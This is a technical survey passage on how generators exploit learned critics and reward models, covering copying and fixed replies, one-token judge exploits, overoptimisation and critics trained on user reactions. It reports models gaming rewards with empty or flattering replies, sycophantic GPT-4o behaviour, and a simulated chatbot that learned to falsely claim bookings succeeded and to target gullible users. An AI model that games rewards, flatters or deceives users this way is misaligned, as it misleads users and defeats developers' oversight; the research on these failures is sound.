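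A real critic may also accept copying because it relies on word overlap, as Sai and colleagues found with their adversarial responses. Including copied or overlapping text among the negative pairs addresses both problems. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) has a PersonaChat test in which one of the wrong candidates is a line from the conversation itself. *Pneg* (2022) prompts a language model to write negatives that resemble the context, and suggests that these push a classifier to look beyond surface similarity. Sai and colleagues' classifier became much more accurate with such negatives, but they didn't train a generator against it.

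Using a prompted language model as the critic doesn't reliably solve the problem either. When Vasselli and colleagues tested GPT-4o on DailyDialog, it rarely preferred repetition. But when asked for a direct score, GPT-3.5 failed to prefer the human response in 48% of cases, and Mixtral in 43%.

### One reply for every conversation

A fixed response is different, because an ideal critic gives it a mediocre score on average. The overall frequency p(r) is the average of p(r|c) over all contexts, so for any one response the ratio p(r|c)/p(r) averages exactly 1. With balanced pairs, the ideal score rises more and more slowly as this ratio grows, so its average can't exceed its value at a ratio of 1, which is 0.5. When the retrieval metric gave the reply about music an average of 0.977, it was making a mistake. (The limit would be lower still if its training used several negatives per true pair.)

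However, a yes-or-no verdict removes much of this protection. For example, a bland reply might be slightly more common than average in 95% of contexts, with a ratio of 1.05, and very unusual in the other 5%, with a ratio of 0.05. Its ideal score averages 0.49, but it passes a cut-off of 0.5 in 95% of contexts, so its average ±1 reward is 0.90. A generator could earn nearly the maximum reward by always giving this reply, even if the critic never made an error.

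A stricter cut-off would help. Since the ratio averages 1, it can reach 2 in at most half of all contexts and 4 in at most a quarter. An ideal critic that required a ratio of 4, which corresponds to a score of 0.8 with balanced pairs, would therefore accept any fixed reply in at most 25% of contexts. However, the generator would also lose reward for ordinary replies that fit many conversations.

Once the generator finds a reply that scores well, nothing in the reward discourages it from repeating that reply. In one of Deriu and colleagues' runs, Blenderbot's average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, while the share of contexts that got its most frequent reply rose from 0% to 94%. The language model loss fell from about 4 to 0.5, which means that the generator's choice of each next word had become nearly deterministic. With so little variation in its samples, it would rarely produce a better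 reply.

### Two generators that agree with each other

The partner-persona system's design suggests a possible weakness that Lu and colleagues do not report. The critic receives only the generated persona and the generated response, so the two generators control its entire input. They could produce "I love music" as the persona and "I love music too" as the response for every user. An ideal critic would accept this pair every time, because music lovers are more likely than other people to say that they love music. The limit on fixed replies doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the critic's other input comes from real data.

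A generated persona in the 2021 paper by Lu and colleagues shows how this could mislead a user. The user's real profile describes a carpenter who plays poker, while the generated persona is a financial analyst for a brewery who goes to the casino at weekends. A reply about working with beer would fit the generated persona and probably earn a reward of +1, but it would puzzle the carpenter.

Some evidence suggests that the generators didn't go far in this direction. During reinforcement learning, the 2021 system became better at predicting users' real personas, which are not an input to the critic. The generated personas were also varied, with a Distinct-2 of 0.056 on the test data, compared with 0.039 for the real ones. But the training was short, so these results don't show what would happen if the generators optimised the reward for longer.

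Two changes would make this kind of agreement harder. The critic could also read the conversation, so that an invented interest in music would have to fit what the user had said. Alternatively, developers could freeze the persona generator and train only the response generator, but in the 2022 version this lost most of the improvement in BLEU.

### Text unlike anything in the critic's training data

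*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) studies coverage with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. The generator receives the first part of a completed grid and must write the rest. The critic is a classifier trained on valid and invalid grids, and the reward is its estimated probability that a grid is valid.

In one experiment, every grid in the critic's training data ended in 1. The critic classified 96.5% of similar test grids correctly. It wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. After reinforcement learning, the generator's average reward was above 0.8, although fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

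A few wrong labels can do similar damage. In another experiment, one million training grids included 500 invalid ones labelled as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The critic's test accuracy was 99.3%. During reinforcement learning, the share of generated grids ending in 7 rose to about 85%, while the share of valid grids stayed below 15%. When a generator was trained by maximum likelihood on the grids labelled as valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid. Such an error barely changes test accuracy because it affects so few test grids, but the generator can produce the affected grids at any frequency.

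Pang and colleagues used a KL penalty in these experiments, but they tuned its strength for the highest reward on validation data. Tuning it this way favours exploitation, because the faulty critic provides the reward. They aimed to show that the problem can occur, not how often it does.

They also found it with real text. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a set of news articles. It was 79% accurate, not much better than Lu and colleagues' critic. The shortest summary in its training data had seven tokens, but after training with this reward, more than 90% of the generator's summaries had at most two. A summary that says almost nothing can't contradict the articles, just as there was no reason for AutoJudge to give an empty reply a low score.

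Modern reward models and judges have the same weakness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, which the policy exploited until training collapsed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a yes-or-no critic for reasoning problems. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. But the policy collapsed to responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them.

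Other judges accepted such empty replies at very different rates on a set of general questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9% and Claude 4 only 0.5%. Larger models in a family were often easier to fool than smaller ones.

### Better negatives and a critic that keeps learning

Adding negative examples worked for Zhao and colleagues, though it did not for Deriu and Cieliebak. Zhao's team had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 problems and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announced a plan without carrying it out. They labelled these fragments "no" and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. On one reasoning dataset, the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a blank reply 0.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a model of the same size trained without the fragments. Acceptance of "Thought process:" fell from 10.9% to 2.0%.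 The judge's agreement with people stayed high, at 0.90 on a scale that corrects for chance.

The difference from AutoJudge may come from the amount of data, from training the whole model instead of one matrix, and from the test. Zhao and colleagues checked their judge against ten empty replies held out of the training data. AutoJudge faced a much harder test, because the generator's training could keep exposing new weaknesses.

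Tests with a fixed list are still worth running because they reveal differences that correlations with human ratings don't show. Vasselli and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses in two ways: as a whole number from 1 to 5, or as an average of the five numbers weighted by the probability it gave to each. The correlations with overall human ratings on DailyDialog were similar, at 0.56 and 0.53. But when a label such as "teacher:" was added before the human response, the unlabelled original did not score higher than the labelled copy in 27% of cases with whole-number scores, compared with 3% with weighted averages.

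Many of these failures were ties. A tie is less dangerous as a reward than a preference for the wrong response, because it doesn't train the generator to start adding the label. But it also doesn't train a generator that already adds the label to stop, and a yes-or-no critic produces far more ties than a five-point scale, so the habit could spread by chance.

A fixed set of negatives covers only the failures that developers think of. The alternative is to keep retraining the critic on the generator's current output. The best evidence for this is Ye and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which training stayed stable only when the critic kept learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* takes a related approach and lets the reward model adapt to the policy's changing internal states.

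Retraining is harder for a relevance critic, because somebody has to decide which of the generator's responses are relevant. Labelling all of them 0 would turn the critic into a selection critic. Pang and colleagues consider repeated human labelling of the newest outputs effective if there is money for enough labels and rounds. A strong language model could supply the labels more cheaply, but the critic might then learn that model's mistakes.

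### When should optimisation stop?

Even an imperfect critic is useful for a while. To measure how long, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained a generator using the smaller models' scores as rewards. This let them track both the score being optimised and the "true" score from the large model.

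The true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in the true score:

- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)
- choosing the best of n responses: d × (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the critic. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning and d = a/(2b) for selection. Beyond the peak, the critic's score keeps rising while the true score falls. With reinforcement learning, the whole gain in true score is lost once d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

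So selection can also over-optimise the critic, but its divergence grows slowly with the number of candidates. For the best of n candidates, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 15 candidates and only about 10 for 60,000. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed much more divergence for the same improvement, but its true score reached a higher peak when they compared the two methods at equal critic scores. Selection is therefore safer, but it doesn't always produce better results.

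More training data for the critic postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula suggests setting K to about log M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one invites over-optimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double log M and raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. A relevance critic learns from matching and mismatched pairs instead of comparisons, so the exact rule may not carry over.

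### Does a KL penalty help?

In theory, a KL penalty should stop a generator from adopting a trick that its starting model hardly ever used. How well this works depends on whether the reward is a yes-or-no verdict or a soft score. On DailyDialog, the retrieval metric scored copying at 0.998 and human responses at 0.928, a difference of 0.07. Under the KL formula derived earlier, the optimal generator with β = 0.1 would multiply the probability of a copied line by a factor twice as large as for a human-like response. With β = 0.01, the factor would be about 1,100 times as large. With a yes-or-no verdict, both would pass and their probabilities would increase by the same factor, so the cut-off is an advantage here.

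Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the generator closer to the starting model, but didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that model. They caution that this result could depend on their settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge and evaluated them with a stronger judge. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all left similar amounts of reward hacking. Pang and colleagues also saw a translation model become repetitive even under a strong penalty, because their reward model had been trained on very few repetitive translations and didn't score them lower.

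The penalty can also do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out that the penalty ties the policy to the starting model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, training without a penalty made reward hacking less common. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

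Changing the penalty during training may work better than keeping it constant. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gradually weakening the penalty beat keeping it fixed, and periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy worked even better.

The other way to limit drift is to stop training early, but the critic's score is a poor guide to when. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that true quality may start to fall while the critic's score is still rising. Santra and colleagues stopped CORAL's training according to the critic's score, which does not protect against this. Lu and colleagues used validation loss, which is safer because it is probably independent of the critic. However, it may also stop training when the generator starts to favour good replies that differ from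 the references.

A detector designed to recognise hacking can also signal when to stop training. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when such a detector found hacking gave better results for Llama 2 than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4.

### Human references and several critics at once

Mixing maximum likelihood into the training should keep the generator close to human text, and adding a second critic should detect faults that the first one misses. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, combined the two. Their generator reads a passage with a marked answer and writes a question for that answer. One reward measured how well a question-answering system could answer the generated question, and another measured how probable the question was under a language model. Maximum likelihood training on human questions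 continued throughout.

With the question-answering reward alone, the generator learned to write questions that pointed to the answer. For a passage about the founders of the Methodist church, it wrote "who in anglicans?" The language model's perplexity on such questions rose by 226. With the language model reward alone, the generator kept repeating a common phrase. Using the two rewards together seemed to solve both problems, since the question-answering score rose and perplexity fell by 16.

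People disagreed. The table gives their average ratings of 300 questions on a 1-to-5 scale. The last system also had a reward from a discriminator that kept learning during training.

| Training | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| With both rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| With both rewards and a discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

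The generator got worse despite the human references, the second reward and the updated discriminator. The generator and critics were small by current standards, and the discriminator seems to have learned little of use, so this result doesn't rule out success with stronger models. Mixing in references worked for Li and colleagues, whose adversarial training broke down without it. But references mainly protect against a general collapse, and Pang and colleagues note that they help less when there are few of them or when maximum likelihood itself produces poor text.

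Deriu and colleagues also tested USR's full score, which combines the retrieval metric with one based on a language model. The template that Blenderbot learned on DailyDialog scored 7.09, below the 7.90 for human responses, but copying the conversation scored 9.43. The generator failed to find this serious weakness in ten runs, so surviving an attack by reinforcement learning doesn't prove that a critic is safe. Deriu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was no known remedy.

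Aouad and colleagues cite several later papers in which combining reward models, or scoring uncertain responses pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation. These methods can only help if the models make different mistakes. Two relevance critics trained on the same random negatives would probably both accept a copied line. Zhao and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote over a judge's answers didn't reliably protect against empty replies.

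Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores to filter or rank finished questions instead of training on them. They hadn't tested this, but their data give a reason to expect it to work. The scores were good at identifying the questions that people rated worst, but poor at distinguishing acceptable questions from excellent ones. A filter only needs to identify the worst questions, whereas training pushes the generator towards ever higher scores, even in the range where they are a poor measure of quality.

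## Do critics trained on users' reactions avoid these failures?

Critics trained on users' reactions avoid some of these failures, because people react to the generator's own responses, including strange ones that no swapped pair would contain. But people also react to things other than quality. Optimising for their reactions led to needless goodbyes in one deployed chatbot and probably contributed to flattery in another, and in simulations it trained a model to lie.

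### What a reaction measures

Developers of a deployed chatbot can log each response with the user's reaction to it, such as pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, adding a heart, writing a long or cheerful message, or leaving. They turn one kind of reaction into a label of 1 or 0 and train a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the response. They can then use the predicted probability to choose among candidate responses, or as a reward in reinforcement learning.

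Liking a response isn't the same as reacting to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also willing to act. If the two are independent for a given context c and response r, an ideal classifier learns

P(reaction | c, r) = P(liking | c, r) × P(acting | c, r).

A missing reaction therefore doesn't reliably mean that the user disliked the reply. Suppose half of the users who like a factual answer copy it, but only 2% of those who like a line of small talk do. Then 20% of users copy a factual answer that 40% like, while only 1.8% copy small talk that 90% like. This matters less when a developer compares replies to the same message, because the ranking is still right if users are equally willing to react to all of them. The ranking goes wrong if one kind of reply,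 such as a warm goodbye, attracts reactions regardless of its quality.

Unlike an ideal relevance critic, an ideal critic trained on users' reactions can give the same reply a high score in every conversation, because users might well like a friendly sentence each time.

### Choosing replies by the expected reaction

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million chatbot turns from the public deployment of Blenderbot, along with what users wrote next. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, to predict one signal about the user's reaction at a time. For each test conversation, a 3-billion-parameter Blenderbot proposed 20 responses and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Blenderbot's parameters never changed, as they would have in reinforcement learning, because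 the classifier was used only to select responses.

In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the selected response, minus the percentage in which they preferred Blenderbot's ordinary one. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label whether responses were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels on such questions matched theirs more than 90% of the time.

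| Label is 1 if the user's next message | Classifier accuracy | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary Blenderbot) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| exists at all | 67.8% | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| has at least 20 words | 76.1% | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| has at least 5 words | 62.4% | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| has at least 5 words and isn't negative | 60.3% | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
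| has at least 5 words and is positive | 67.0% | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| has at least 5 words and is joyful | 67.5% | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The leads for 20-word messages and joyful messages were statistically significant at the 5% level. Some of the benefit comes from choosing among 20 candidates, whatever the criterion. When Pang and colleagues picked the candidate with the highest probability under Blenderbot, they got a lead of 3 points. In direct comparisons with those responses, the 20-word signal led by 7.5 points and the joy signal by 4. The leads in the table may be slightly too high, because the researchers collected a second batch of human judgements only for signals that had done well in the first.

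Selecting for any reply didn't improve the responses and raised the share that were controversial from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because provoking people keeps them talking. Selecting for joy halved the share, from 17% to 8.5%. With 200 responses per signal, the fall is unlikely to be chance, but the evidence for the rise is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could easily be noise.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more turns the user would stay, which might seem a better sign of satisfaction than the next message. They dropped this signal because the classifier's accuracy stayed below 60%. A single response apparently contains little information about how the rest of a conversation will go.

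### Training on predicted hearts

Reinforcement learning on reactions requires far more data than most developers have. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a critic on the heart emoji that users of Meta's AI chatbot can add to a response. They chose hearts partly because early use of them predicted whether a user would still be active in the second week slightly better than thumbs up did. About one response in 1,000 gets a heart, so collecting the 100,000 responses with hearts in the critic's training data would take about 100 million logged responses.

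The other 900,000 training examples had no heart, so hearts were about 100 times as common in the training data as in real use, which inflates the critic's scores. For an ideal critic trained on this data, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real chance of a heart of about 0.9%, nine times the average. A yes-or-no cut-off at 0.5 would therefore reject almost everything. Han and colleagues used the soft score as the reward.

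A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was fine-tuned with three critics, for helpfulness, safety and predicted heart reactions from users. In each round, the model wrote four responses per prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts varied. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

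| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a confidence interval of 1% to 19%.

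Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness from 1.53 to 1.28 as 16%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the helpfulness critic was trained on comparisons, so its scale has no natural zero. If these are raw scores, a gap of 0.25 means the original model's response would win about 56% of comparisons.

The model trained with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people often add a heart as they leave. The data probably included few badly timed goodbyes, so the critic had little chance to learn that they annoy people. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

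Goodbyes explain very little of the gain, though. They appeared in about 2% more responses, so even if each one doubled the chance of a heart, the total number of hearts would have risen by about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

This critic kept predicting its target fairly well, unlike AutoJudge, which gave its highest ratings to empty replies. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two models, within the margin of error of the actual increases in hearts. The harm came mostly from qualities that hearts don't measure. For instance, Han and colleagues found that the critic was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

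### Back to selection

Another team at Meta decided against using such critics as rewards. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including a thumbs up and whether the user would continue within ten minutes. They then identified four biases:

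- Users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question but often did to the final answer, so the critic favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the critic could score the type of conversation instead of the response.
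- The critic relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

The last two biases should largely cancel when a critic compares replies to the same message, because the replies share a history. The first two still affect the comparison.

Nie and colleagues now use these classifiers only to help rank sampled responses, and they use the best responses for supervised fine-tuning. Their main reward comes from annotators' comparisons of responses, but it also has problems. On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but on internal test conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, active users engaged with the twelfth version 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

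Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement. However, the whole process was aimed at increasing engagement, and people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

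The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, but it fits the experiment with hearts, where increasing the weight on reactions lowered the helpfulness score even though the helpfulness critic stayed in place.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' reactions. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the standard offline tests looked good too. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model. If a reward and an evaluation both depend on whether users are pleased, the evaluation can't show that a model has become too eager to please them.

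In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This is sensible, but Pang and colleagues could not predict even the length of a conversation, which suggests that it is difficult to trace a long-term outcome to one response.

### Learning from yes-or-no labels without a critic

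Developers can also train a generator directly on liked and disliked responses. Solving the earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty for the reward gives

R(r) = β log[P(r | c)/P₀(r | c)] + a constant for the context,

so the generator's own probabilities can take the place of a critic's score. Binary classifier optimisation treats this log-ratio as a classifier's output and trains it with cross-entropy on the yes-or-no labels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) compares the log-ratio with a reference point, the generator's average shift from its starting model, and pushes liked responses above it and disliked ones below. Neither method needs two responses to the same message, which suits thumbs data.

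Training on user feedback without a critic still gives the generator an incentive to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO over several rounds. In each round, language models playing users rated conversations with the newest version, which was then trained on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

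In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

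In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2% were gullible and liked being told to give in to temptation. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the conversation and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training. When all users gave exploitable feedback, mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

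Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harmful replies, so these results can't show how common such users are. But the booking example doesn't depend on users being gullible, since anyone would be pleased to hear that their booking had gone through.

Some evidence suggests that real users also reward harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This is a correlation, and people who seek reassurance may simply give more positive feedback. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, so the problem would barely affect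 average ratings.

Users can also come to regret acting on a response after they have rated it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wished they hadn't. Any thumbs up they gave the draft would already have been logged. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs never expressed regret.

### Getting more from the same users

Several methods from 2026 try to get better information from users' behaviour. Wang and colleagues train two models together, one to predict whether a user likes a response and the other to predict whether the user would react to it. When a user doesn't react, the models as trained so far estimate the probability that the user was satisfied but passive, and training counts the response as partly positive.

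Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if those estimates are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the logs show only the product of the two probabilities. If 10% of users copy a response, it could be that 20% like it and half of those copy it, or that half like it and 20% of those copy it. Wang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, but they simulated the missing reactions from datasets with known ratings, so the method still needs to be tested on real logs.

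Another option is to record behaviour that users produce without deciding to react. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowdworkers as they read responses to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. The signals exist only for responses that somebody has read, so they can help label logged responses but can't score a new sample during training. Many users would also object to a chatbot that tracks their eyes.

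*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from the text of the user's next message instead of reducing it to a yes or no. A complaint such as "that's too long" can then indicate what to change. In an example with Qwen3-8B, a follow-up unrelated to the response produced almost no update, whereas a critic that predicts whether the user replies would count that follow-up as a success.

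### Swapped pairs compared with reactions

The two kinds of label have different strengths:

| | Swapped pairs | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| What the label records | Whether the texts originally belonged together | Whether a user reacted in a particular way |
| Ideal score | How much more common the response is here than overall | The probability of that reaction |
| Responses covered | Human-written ones | The deployed chatbot's own |
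| Cost | Almost nothing once a dataset exists | No annotators, but a deployed chatbot with many users |
| What it misses | Fluency, truth and any text the critic doesn't read | Silent users, later regret and errors users can't see |
| What generators exploit | Copying and fixed replies | Goodbyes, flattery and hidden errors |

Reactions have an advantage in coverage because they apply to the responses a generator sends to users. If it started sending empty replies, users would presumably stop adding hearts, and the next critic could learn from that. Developers therefore wouldn't need to find other people to label new responses when they retrain a critic, although users would have to put up with the bad responses first.

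The critic has to be retrained often. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons collected up to late September 2024, it was right 72.5% of the time on test data from the latest batch but only 57.2% on the batch from October. Annotators labeled those comparisons, but a critic trained on users' reactions probably also becomes less accurate as the chatbot and its users change.

Individual reactions are also less direct than comparisons, because each user reacts to only one response. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up pairs from a public dataset of human comparisons and keeping one response from each, with a label of 1 or 0. A critic trained on these separate responses was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full comparisons. But every response in that test had a deliberate label, and the drop in accuracy could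 be much larger in real logs, where 999 responses in 1,000 have no heart.

The two sources could be combined. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, which should rule out a goodbye in the middle of a conversation. In chit-chat, a relevance critic that is given the conversation could also filter out these goodbyes, since people rarely say goodbye just after a question. It would be less useful against flattery, which is usually on topic.
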